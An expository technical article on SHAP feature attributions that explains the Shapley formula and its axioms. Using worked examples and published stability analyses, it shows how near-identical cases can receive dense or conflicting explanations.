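# Conflicting and dense SHAP explanations for similar cases

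## What SHAP computes, and what counts as conflict and sparsity

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains single predictions of machine-learning models. It gives every input feature a score, which can be positive or negative, and the scores add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP is now one of the most widely used explanation methods, but people whose data barely differ can receive conflicting scores, and the list of scores is usually long because few features get a score of exactly zero.

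### From a prediction to a list of scores

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features and returns one number, such as the probability that a borrower will repay. An instance $x$ is one case, described by its feature values, and $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for it. A lender that needs a yes-or-no decision compares this number with a threshold. SHAP is a local method because it explains $f$ at one instance, and post-hoc because it explains a finished model without changing it. For each prediction, it returns a list of $d$ scores, called an attribution.

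To divide a payoff among players, the Shapley value needs to know what every possible team would have earned. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use a company as their illustration: the day's profit depends on which employees turn up, and each employee's share is an average of the amounts by which profit rises when he or she joins a group of colleagues. A model comes with no such table of team results, since most models that expect ten features cannot run on four. SHAP has to construct one. For a set $S$ of features that count as known, it holds those features at their values in $x$, fills in the others from a row of the reference population (also called background data, and often a sample of the training data), runs the model, repeats this for every row, and takes the average:

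$$v_x(S)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{b\in E} f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

Here $E$ is the reference population, $b$ is one row of it, and $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. With no feature known, the set value is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is $f(x)$. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)\bigr]$$

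where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature $i$ joins the known features in $S$. The fraction in front looks worse than it is. Shuffle the $d$ features into a random order and reveal them one at a time: the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features that can precede $i$, and 1/3 for the pair. The weights add up to one, so a score is an average contribution over all orders. In any single order the contributions lead step by step from the average prediction to $f(x)$, which is why the scores always sum to the difference between the two.

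SHAP scores depend heavily on the choice of reference population. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a model that multiplies two features, $f = x_1x_2$, at the instance (1, 1). If the reference population is the single row (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2. If it is the row (1, 0), the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1. The model, instance and prediction are the same in both calculations, and both sets of scores are correct, because a score is always relative to the reference population. Chen and colleagues give a practical example in which the reference population is older men, so the scores explain why one older man's predicted mortality differs from that of older men in general.

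Each score is a sum over $2^{d-1}$ feature sets, and Sarpong and Commey say exact evaluation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, estimates the scores by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of feature sets, so its estimates have some sampling error. For decision trees and tree ensembles, TreeSHAP uses the branching structure to compute the scores exactly without going through every set.

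### What the axioms require

The usual argument for SHAP is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them get equal scores.
- Null player: a feature that changes no set's value gets a score of zero.
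- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Lundberg and Lee start from a different list of conditions: local accuracy (their name for efficiency), missingness (a feature absent from the input scores zero) and consistency (if a change in the model leaves a feature's contribution to every set at least as large as before, its score must not fall). They wrongly held that symmetry follows from consistency. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample that reveals the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. If two features are worth 1 each on their own and 3 together, this rule gives one of them 2 and the other 1, although they are interchangeable, and it still meets all three conditions. The Shapley value gives each 1.5. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The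 Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already made the same objection using a product of three features.

Every condition on these lists concerns the scores of one instance at a time. Additivity and consistency involve a second model but still only one instance, so no condition requires SHAP to give similar scores to similar cases. Sarpong and Commey list that requirement separately, under robustness, as either continuity or the stricter Lipschitz stability, which requires a constant $L$ such that two attributions never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between their instances. Among the Shapley axioms, efficiency comes closest. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that it implies two instances with identical attributions must have the same prediction. The converse does not hold, because two instances can share a prediction and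 nearly all their feature values and still have different attributions.

The axioms also don't limit how many scores can differ from zero. Only the null-player axiom requires a zero score, and it applies only if adding the feature to any set of other features leaves that set's value unchanged. With ten features, there are 512 such sets. Zeros are rare even in a linear model, where the score of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean in the reference population. This score is zero only if the model ignores the feature or the instance's value is exactly the mean. If the model uses age and the population's mean age is 43.7, a patient aged 44 gets a nonzero score for age.

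A feature can also score zero when the axiom does not require it, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two features equals 1, and 0 otherwise, and we explain the instance (1, 1) against the reference row (0, 0). Each feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both score zero, although changing either one would flip the output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues more generally that the absolute size of a Shapley value need not track the feature's importance. A zero therefore does not prove that a feature is irrelevant, and a small non-zero score may mean very little.

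### Two ways to treat an unknown feature

The set value defined above draws the unknown features from the reference population regardless of the known ones. This is interventional SHAP, which Chen and colleagues call marginal. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that match the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, then assumed independent features to compute it. The two versions differ unless the features are independent. Interventional SHAP can combine a heavy patient's weight with a slim patient's body mass index, so the model makes a prediction for a body that cannot exist. Conditional SHAP avoids such combinations, but it gives a feature some of the credit for the effects of features correlated with it.

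How a Shapley calculation handles unknown features affects the length of an explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, and only three features had non-zero coefficients after fitting: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. A Shapley calculation that replaces unknown features with fixed baseline values gave the other seven a score of zero. The conditional version gave those seven non-zero scores, though the model does not use them. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Conditional SHAP still ranks body mass index high because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Neither result violates the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the values assigned to sets of features. Learning a patient's body mass index changes the conditional average,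 so it is not a null player in those values even though it has no effect on the mortality model's output.

Conditional SHAP can also be unstable for reasons that have little to do with the model. Suppose SHAP averages only over rows that match exactly, and every measurement of a patient is unique in the data, as easily happens with continuous measurements. Once any one feature is known, the only matching row is the patient's own, so every non-empty set of features has the value $f(x)$. The first feature in each order is then credited with the whole difference between $f(x)$ and the average prediction, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten scores identical in their diabetes example. Counting close rows as matches reduces the problem but requires choosing how close they must be. Chen and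 colleagues prefer to fit a separate model for the conditional averages, which introduces its own approximation errors. The interventional version is easier to compute, and KernelSHAP uses it by default.

### Conflict

The SHAP attributions for two loan applicants who differ only by $500 in yearly income can conflict in sign, order, size, or all three at once. The signs conflict if, for example, income scores +0.10 for one applicant and −0.08 for the other. The order conflicts if debt has the largest score for one applicant and age has the largest for the other. The sizes conflict if debt scores −0.30 for one applicant and −0.05 for the other.

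Two explanations conflict only if they differ markedly. In the linear model, an applicant just above the mean income and another just below it get income scores of opposite sign, but both scores are close to zero, so the change of sign is not meaningful. Two features with almost equal scores can also swap ranks without a meaningful change in the explanation.

"Nearby" also needs a definition, because the data do not determine one. If distance is the sum of the raw differences, one year of age counts as much as one dollar of income. Dividing each feature by its spread in the population produces different neighbours, and a category such as occupation has no natural distance. Any figure for how often SHAP conflicts on similar cases depends on how distance is defined, as does the constant in the Lipschitz condition.

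If no set value changes by more than $\varepsilon$ between two neighbouring instances, every bracket in the Shapley formula changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so does the score, which is a weighted average of the brackets. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) contains a general continuity result of this kind. Any sharp difference in size between the neighbours' scores must therefore come from the set values, and so from the model and the reference population, rather than from the formula. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion: SHAP is guaranteed to be stable only if the model is smooth and the reference data are well behaved.

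One of those set values is the prediction itself, and if it jumps, efficiency forces the scores to change too. It is more troublesome when the prediction stays the same but other set values jump. For example, a decision tree may split at age 45 in a branch that neither of two applicants, aged 44 and 46, reaches with their real data. When SHAP combines each applicant's age with other features from the reference population, some of these combinations do reach that branch, so the two applicants get different scores for age. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) add in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that scores can also jump between similar cases in models without interactions, if the functions inside them are complex enough.

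However, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) treats "similar objects, similar explanations" as a separate axiom and reports that SHAP met it in all 5,355 explanations tested. LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around each instance, failed four times. The test measured the correlation between the similarity of objects and the similarity of their explanations. That correlation can be almost perfect across a whole data set even when a few close neighbours get very different explanations, and these are the cases that lead to complaints.

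Two conflicting lists of SHAP scores may both be exact Shapley values, and the conflict may accurately reflect a model that behaves erratically. The problem is that someone who sees only one list may assume it also applies to similar cases. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in savings, and learns that the bank would have lent to her with $14,000 in her account. She may well assume that the same advice holds for others of about her age, income and savings. Their example uses a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would reverse the decision, but people can draw the same inference from SHAP scores. A doctor may do so when asking how the prediction would change if a patient's blood pressure were slightly different, since the patient with that blood pressure is also a nearby instance. Neither the applicant nor the doctor can tell from a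 single attribution whether the inference is safe.

### Sparsity

An attribution is sparse if few of its scores are non-zero, and dense if most are. Chen and colleagues compare estimation methods on three data sets, which have 10, 79 and 280 features. If a model uses all 280 features, SHAP can give 280 non-zero scores for every prediction. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change, or a doctor with a few minutes per patient, has to pick out a handful of them.

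If software shows only the ten largest scores, the display is shorter but the attribution is just as dense. The displayed scores no longer add up to the difference they are supposed to explain, and the hidden scores may be large in total. For example, seventy scores of 0.01 add up to 0.7, which is more than a single score of 0.5.

Either density or conflict can occur without the other. A linear model with 280 non-zero coefficients gives dense attributions, but a small change in one feature changes only that feature's score, and does so proportionally. A model that uses only two of 280 features has at most two non-zero interventional scores, but both can change abruptly between neighbouring cases if the model's output jumps between those cases.

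## A three-feature model worked by hand

Three features are enough to produce both conflict and density, and few enough to check every number with a pencil. The model is

$$f(x)=g\,x_1+(1-g)\,x_2$$

where $g$ depends only on the third feature and rises steeply from 0 to 1 as $x_3$ crosses zero. A lender could use something like it for small firms. Let $x_1$ be the firm's payment record (+1 if good, −1 if bad), $x_2$ its collateral, marked the same way, and $x_3$ its age minus five years. The prediction then depends on the payment record for older firms and on the collateral for younger ones.

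The features are independent, each mark is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the ages are symmetric around five years, so $g$ averages 1/2 and the average prediction is 0. Because the features are independent, the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP does not affect the calculations below.

### Eight set values, three scores

The applicant to explain has two good marks, $x_1=x_2=1$. An unknown mark averages out to 0, and an unknown age turns $g$ into 1/2. That gives all eight set values:

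| Known features | Set value | Firm just over five ($g=1$) | Firm just under five ($g=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | $g$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | $1-g$ | 0 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Written out for three features, as in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), the Shapley formula has four terms. The payment record can join the empty set, the collateral, the age, or both of them, and its four contributions are 1/2, 1/2, $g$ and $g$:

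$$\phi_1=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\,g+\tfrac13\,g=\tfrac14+\tfrac g2$$

For the collateral, $1-g$ takes the place of $g$:

$$\phi_2=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16(1-g)+\tfrac13(1-g)=\tfrac34-\tfrac g2$$

The age changes nothing when it joins the empty set or the pair of marks, and its other two contributions cancel:

$$\phi_3=\tfrac16\left(g-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-g\right)=0$$

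The scores add up to 1, as they must.

Suppose two such firms are on either side of five years old. If $g$ is the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-1000x_3})$, it is within 0.0001 of 0 or 1 once a firm is four days from its fifth birthday, so the firms can be just eight days apart in age. Both have good marks and get a prediction of 1. The older firm's scores are (3/4, 1/4, 0) and the younger firm's are (1/4, 3/4, 0), so each owner would name a different feature as the main reason for the same result.

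Varying the age $x_3$ of either firm would not change its prediction, because with two good marks $g+(1-g)$ is 1 at any age. But predictions for firms with one good mark and one bad one jump between −1 and +1 at age five, and SHAP includes such firms in its calculation whenever it fills in an unknown mark. Stable scores therefore require the model to be smooth over all the feature combinations SHAP evaluates, not just along the line between the two applicants.

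### The same prediction with opposite signs

A small change to the model makes the signs conflict as well. Let

$$f(x)=(2g-1)(x_1-x_2)$$

and keep the same applicant. The difference between the marks is zero, so the prediction is 0 at every age. Six of the eight set values are also 0. The exceptions are $2g-1$, when the record and the age are known, and $1-2g$, when the collateral and the age are known. The scores come to

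$$\phi_1=\tfrac{2g-1}{2},\qquad \phi_2=-\tfrac{2g-1}{2},\qquad \phi_3=0$$

or (1/2, −1/2, 0) just above zero and (−1/2, 1/2, 0) just below. The prediction equals the average prediction on both sides, so in one sense there is nothing to explain, yet one firm reads that its good payment record raised the output and the other reads that it lowered it.

### Interactions let one feature move another's score

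The first model is the average of the two marks plus half of the second model:

$$g\,x_1+(1-g)\,x_2=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(2g-1)(x_1-x_2)$$

By the additivity axiom, the model's scores are the sum of the scores for its two terms. The average of the marks contributes (1/2, 1/2, 0) on both sides of the fifth birthday. The other term contributes (1/4, −1/4, 0) on one side and (−1/4, 1/4, 0) on the other, so all of the conflict comes from the term in which age interacts with the marks.

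This holds for any model. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that SHAP amounts to breaking the model into main effects, each a function of one feature, and interaction terms, each a function of several. A feature's score is its main effect, plus half of every two-feature interaction it belongs to, plus a third of every three-feature interaction, and so on. Here the payment record has a main effect of 1/2 and an interaction of $g-\tfrac12$ with age, so its score is 1/2 plus half of $g-\tfrac12$, which is $\tfrac14+\tfrac g2$ again. When the firm's age changes the interaction, the payment record's score changes by half as much, even if the payment record itself stays the same.

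An additive model has only main effects, so each score depends only on its own feature. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP recovers each feature's function exactly, even when the features are correlated. If two applicants differ only in age, only the score for age can change, and it changes by exactly as much as the prediction does, so if the prediction is the same, all the scores are too. If the applicants differ in two features, those two scores can change in opposite directions and leave the prediction the same, but a score can change without its own feature changing only if the model has an interaction.

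The other extreme is a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with mean zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that every feature then gets the same score, $f(x)/d$, however much the feature values differ. If three features have values 10, 0.1 and 1, the prediction is 1 and each feature scores 1/3. Changing the second value from 0.1 to −0.1 changes all three scores to −1/3.

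The kind of model can't be identified from the scores alone. The additive model $0.75x_1+0.25x_2$ gives an applicant with two good marks (3/4, 1/4, 0), the same list as the older firm's. Under the additive model, every firm with two good marks gets that list, while under the switching model the list changes when a firm turns five. Bordt and von Luxburg propose listing interactions separately. In the switching model, the two marks would then score 1/2 each for both firms. The older firm would also get +1/2 for record and age together and −1/2 for collateral and age together, and the younger firm would get the reverse. The two lists would then differ only in the entries that involve age, as they should. But each list would have four non-zero entries instead of two, and with ten features a list that includes every pair can have 55.

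Fitted models contain such switches too. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, splits a feature's effect into a part it has alone and a part that depends on the other features. In a model of medical insurance charges, the second part of smoking's effect changes sign at a body mass index of 30. Smoking also has a large effect alone, so its total effect need not change sign, but two smokers on either side of that threshold can still get noticeably different explanations. In random forests trained on four data sets, Oh also compared pairs of features whose SHAP scores had the same sign and differed in size by at most 10%. In 45–57% of these pairs, the two features acted in different ways, for example when context amplified one and made the other redundant. The comparison used only the 812 of 3,360 labels that were clear-cut, so the percentage is weak evidence about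 the less clear majority.

### Why the unused feature keeps a quarter

For the firm just over five years old, $g$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $f=x_1$. Collateral no longer appears in the formula, but its SHAP value is still 1/4. In the orders where age is revealed before collateral, collateral contributes 0 because the model is already known to use only the payment record. In the orders where collateral is revealed before age, $g$ still has its average of 1/2, so a good mark for collateral adds 1/2. These make up three of the six possible orders, so the average contribution is half of 1/2, or 1/4.

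SHAP explanations can be dense even without sampling error or correlated features, because SHAP averages over the whole population, including firms to which a different part of the model applies. A feature that matters only for those firms can therefore get a nonzero score here. A large model with many such branches could use a short formula for each applicant, while SHAP gives each one a long list of nonzero scores.

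Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, make this the basis of a general objection. Their model equals $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$ when $x_5$ is zero or negative and $a_3x_3+a_4x_4$ when it is positive, with independent, normally distributed features. For a case with negative $x_5$ the third feature has no place in the formula, yet they prove that its score is

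$$\phi_3=K\,a_3\,(x_3-E[x_3])$$

where $K$ is a positive constant. The proof sorts the feature sets by whether they contain $x_5$. If they do, adding $x_3$ changes nothing; if they don't, it changes the set value by $a_3(x_3-E[x_3])$ times the probability that $x_5$ is positive. Since $x_3$ precedes $x_5$ in half of all orders, $K$ is half that probability, which is the same 1/4 that the collateral keeps. Amoukou and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are global rather than local.

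The leftover score can also be large. Multiplying the collateral term in the lending model by four gives $f=g\,x_1+4(1-g)\,x_2$. The firm just over five still has a prediction of exactly $x_1$, which is 1, but its scores are now (3/4, 1, −3/4). The largest score belongs to collateral, which is not in the firm's formula. Keeping only the top few scores would therefore not reliably remove the unused features, and it might remove the used one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) likewise reports functions for which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

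*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) extends the result to models made of linear pieces on box-shaped regions. Amoukou and Brunel argue that a sound local method should assign zero attribution to a feature that neither influences the output nor depends statistically on one that does. A defender of SHAP can accept that principle but deny that SHAP violates it, since collateral does influence the output for other firms, though not for this one. The dispute is about how much of the model a "local" explanation may take into account.

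Their own method, R-LOCO, groups cases that have similar losses in accuracy when each feature is left out, and uses each feature's loss as its score within the group. For the original lending model, the exact scores are (1, 0, 0) for one firm and (0, 1, 0) for the other, so the unused feature now scores 0. But the main scores differ by 1 between the two firms, which are eight days apart, compared with 1/2 under SHAP. In this example, R-LOCO makes the explanations less dense but doubles the conflict between them.

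The zero for age is harder to judge. It is right in the sense that changing only the age does nothing for an applicant with two good marks, but the age also determines which mark counts. Age scores zero because its positive interaction with the payment record cancels its negative interaction with the collateral, which Bordt and von Luxburg note can happen. Oh's method would also label the age "inactive" for this applicant. If the collateral were bad and the record good, the older firm's age would score 1/2.

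A different calculation avoids the cancellation by dividing the variance of predictions across the population among the features, instead of dividing a single prediction. Amoukou and Brunel point out that its contributions are never negative, so they cannot offset each other. With $g$ as a sharp step, the payment record and the collateral each account for 3/8 of the variance and age for the remaining 1/4. But these shares describe the lender's model as a whole and don't explain any individual applicant's prediction.

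### Both answers are correct

These calculations are correct. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) describes an interventional score as the expected change in the output when a random individual, already given some of the applicant's feature values, receives one more. For the payment record, that change is 3/4 if the applicant's firm is just over five and 1/4 if it is just under. The two lists differ because the model treats the firms differently. A method that gave both firms (1/2, 1/2, 0) would be stable but would hide that difference.

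In the second model, the reversed signs are even useful. If the payment record turned bad, the older firm's output would fall from 0 to −2 and the younger firm's would rise from 0 to +2. The two firms should therefore get opposite advice about the record, and its scores have the right sign for each.

The defence is weaker for density. Kumar and colleagues describe the scores as explaining why the model predicted $f(x)$ rather than the average, and they object that the average may not correspond to any case. In the lending model the average is 0, while almost every firm gets a prediction close to −1 or +1. The owner of the older firm is more likely to ask what would happen if the collateral lost its good mark. The prediction would stay at 1. The 1/4 beside "collateral" correctly answers a question about the population, but the owner has no reason to suspect that it answers that question instead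 of their own.

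## The 2018 test of how far explanations move when the input barely moves

The lending model's formula shows where the scores jump. Few fitted models have a formula short enough to read, so someone has to search for neighbouring cases with conflicting scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) turned that search into a measurement in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, credit them with the first stability metric for explanations of single predictions.

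### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that if a small change to the input hardly affects the prediction, it should hardly affect the explanation either. Their first reason is that an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it. Their second is that anyone who uses the explanation in place of the model, to predict what would happen in a slightly different case, needs it to hold for that case too.

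The first reason needs some adjusting for SHAP. In a linear model, a feature's score changes whenever the feature does, even though the model behaves the same way everywhere. What matters is how fast the scores change. The local Lipschitz estimate measures this as

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the attribution for instance $x$, $x'$ is a neighbour at most $\varepsilon$ away, and the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean distance. If moving one feature by 0.1 raises one score by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4, the attribution has moved by 0.5 and the ratio is 5. The maximum covers only the neighbourhood of $x$, because very different inputs can reasonably have very different explanations.

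The estimate depends on the units of the model's output, so no particular value counts as good. A linear model whose largest coefficient is 3 has an estimate of 3, and expressing its output in percent instead of fractions raises that to 300. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore use the estimate only to compare explanation methods with each other.

Finding the maximum ratio is hard because explainers usually have no derivative to guide the search, and every attempt requires computing a complete explanation. The 2018 test used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the ratio from the neighbours tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. Each feature could move by up to 0.1. SHAP and LIME got 40 attempts per instance because they are slow, and the other methods got 200. A search this short can easily miss the worst neighbour, which makes the estimate too low. Random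 estimation error can make it too high. For example, if two runs on the same instance differ by 0.01, a neighbour at a distance of 0.001 can show a ratio of 10 even though the underlying explanation hasn't changed.

For categorical data, where a shift of 0.1 means nothing, the 2018 test searched only among existing cases. One such dataset was COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants. The test used about 600 test cases from it and a logistic regression model.

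### Stable for a line, unstable for a small network

The first demonstration uses artificial data with two features, so the whole model can be shown in one plot. For a linear classifier, SHAP and LIME both gave neighbouring points similar explanations. For a two-layer neural network, both methods' explanations varied considerably between some neighbours, and the two methods often disagreed with each other.

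They then trained random forests on several public datasets from the UCI repository and ran the search on sampled test points (200 per dataset according to the text, 100 according to the chart's caption). The chart gives the estimates for SHAP and LIME, and a worked example from the Boston housing data shows two almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations. Image classifiers had the same problem. Two pictures of a dog looked the same and got almost identical probabilities, 0.7308 and 0.7307, but a gradient-based method explained them very differently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found methods that query the model from outside, such as SHAP and LIME, less stable overall than gradient-based ones. Sampling noise might explain part of that ranking, but the shorter search can't, since it would make SHAP and LIME look more stable.

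*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) reports average local Lipschitz values over 20 tabular datasets. With logistic regression, the average was 0.172 for SHAP and 2.17 for LIME. With naive Bayes, another simple classifier, it was 0.441 for SHAP and 2.621 for LIME. SHAP was more stable by this measure, but the test was an easy one. The study explained the log odds, which in both kinds of model is a sum of one function per feature, so no feature could change another's score through an interaction. It also used only three neighbours per instance, made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to standardised data, which is not a small change. The averages are therefore weak evidence about close neighbours in a model with interactions.

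### Two bounds

Some of the movement in SHAP scores is unavoidable. The scores of two instances add up to their predictions minus the same average, so the changes in the scores must add up to the change in the prediction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl[\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')\bigr]=f(x)-f(x')$$

If a model with ten features changes its prediction by 0.30 between two inputs $x$ and $x'$, at least one feature's score must change by 0.03 or more. The attribution vector must move a Euclidean distance of at least $|f(x)-f(x')|/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.095 here.

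This lower bound is a problem for the UCI test. A random forest's prediction is constant between split points and jumps at them, and two instances on either side of a split can be arbitrarily close together. With the jump of 0.30, the ratio is at least 95 for neighbours 0.001 apart and at least 950 for neighbours 0.0001 apart. The true maximum near such a split is infinite. The search returns a finite number only because it never gets arbitrarily close, so that number depends on the search as much as on SHAP.

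There is also an upper bound if the model is smooth. Suppose $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that the predictions for any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features of $x$ and $x'$ from the same reference rows. For each row, the two completed inputs differ only in the known features, so they are no further apart than $x$ and $x'$ themselves. Averaging over the rows gives

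$$|v_x(S)-v_{x'}(S)|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every set $S$. A score can change by at most twice as much as the set values do, so

$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')|\le 2L\,\|x-x'\|$$

and the whole attribution moves by at most $2\sqrt d\,L$ times the distance.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove the step for set values in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* and show that conditional SHAP needs a larger constant, $L+2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest absolute value a prediction can have, and $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the unknown features can change when the known ones do. $M$ is zero when the features are independent. For two standardised, normally distributed features and a model that outputs probabilities, their formula adds about 3 to $L$ at a correlation of 0.9 and about 10 at 0.99. Correlations in the data can therefore move conditional scores even if the model is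 quite flat.

Because $L$ is defined over any two inputs, it depends on the steepest change anywhere in the model. In the lending model, that change happens for firms with one good mark and one bad one, whose prediction rises or falls at a rate of 500 per year of age on their fifth birthday. The upper bound therefore allows each score to differ by about 22 between the two firms eight days apart, while the actual difference was 1/2. The bound holds, but it is only informative for models much smoother than this one.

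### Astuteness

Few neural networks are smooth for every pair of inputs, but many are smooth for most pairs. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) uses this weaker condition, called probabilistic Lipschitzness. A model meets it if, among pairs of cases drawn from the data that are at most $r$ apart, a share of at least $1-\alpha$ have predictions that differ by no more than $L$ times the distance between the cases.

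An explainer's astuteness is the share of nearby pairs of cases whose attributions differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the cases. An astuteness of 1 means that all nearby pairs meet this limit. Unlike the local Lipschitz estimate, which describes the worst neighbour of one instance, astuteness describes typical pairs across a population. A bank's explainer with an astuteness of 0.99 could still give conflicting explanations to one nearby pair in a hundred.

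Their theorem for SHAP guarantees astuteness of at least $1-\beta$ when $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$, the same constant as in the upper bound. It covers the version of SHAP that replaces unknown features with zeros, which means the reference population is a single row of zeros. The proof uses the same approach.

The weak point is $\beta$. Khan and colleagues state only that it is at least as large as $\alpha$ and approaches $\alpha$ if inputs containing zeros are extremely rare in the data. But SHAP evaluates the model on those inputs, and if they are rare, $\alpha$ barely reflects how the model behaves on them. Suppose two features always lie between 1 and 3, and the model returns 0 for all such inputs. If zero replaces the second feature, the model returns 1 when the first feature exceeds 2. It returns 0 for all other inputs. The model is perfectly smooth on the data, so $\alpha$ is 0, but the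 first feature's score jumps from 0 to 1/2 as its value passes 2. Smoothness on real cases is therefore not enough, but the guarantee is safe if $L$ also holds for the artificial inputs, as Lin and colleagues assume.

The experiments support the general idea. Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit and no limit on its Lipschitz constant. The stronger the limit, the smaller the $\lambda$ at which astuteness reached 1, for SHAP and for two other explainers. They also compared measured astuteness with the theoretical minimum for four kinds of classifier on seven datasets. SHAP's astuteness was always above the minimum, by an average of 0.04 to 0.76 depending on the classifier and dataset. Astuteness can't exceed 1, so a gap of 0.76 means the minimum predicted almost nothing. For this comparison, Khan and colleagues set $r$ to the median distance between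 training points, so half of all pairs counted as "nearby".

Whether SHAP or LIME had higher astuteness depended on the model. LIME scored higher on all four datasets with neural networks, while SHAP scored higher on three of the four with logistic regression. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, averaged over a range of $\lambda$, SHAP scored 0.130 and LIME 0.506 with a neural network. With logistic regression, SHAP scored 0.177 and LIME 0.045. These comparisons are rough because a fixed $\lambda$ favours whichever method produces smaller numbers.

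### Should the explanation of an unstable model be stable?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mostly treat instability as a defect of the explainer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that requiring explanations to be robust should help researchers find the faithful ones, which reflect how the model reaches its output.

Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model automatically gets robust explanations. This suggests that a faithful explanation of an erratic model has to be erratic too. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test with the same logic for explanations written in words. The test adds random noise to the inputs and checks whether the labels and the explanations become unstable at the same noise levels. If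 the labels change and the explanation stays the same, something is wrong with the explanation.

When the prediction jumps, the lower bound shows that Tan and Tian are right. The scores add up to the prediction, so they have to change with it, and a method that held them fixed would violate efficiency. The upper bound also supports Tan and Tian, because interventional SHAP can't produce wildly unstable scores from a smooth model.

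It is less clear who is right when the predictions are equal, as for the two firms with good marks. The lower bound is then zero, so the scores need not differ, but the upper bound allows them to differ a lot because $L$ accounts for steep regions that neither firm is in. Those regions are a real part of the model, but the choice of reference population brought them into the explanation. If the reference population contained only firms with two good marks, every combination SHAP tried would get a prediction of 1. All the scores would then be 0 for both firms, and the conflict would disappear without any change to the model. In such cases it makes little sense to attribute the conflict to the model or the explainer alone.

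Other explainers have an explicit setting for this. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over random points around an instance, and a simplified LIME for continuous features. They prove that both have a Lipschitz constant of at most the model's steepest slope divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the random points. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this limit without changing the model, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood and less of the model's behaviour at the instance itself.

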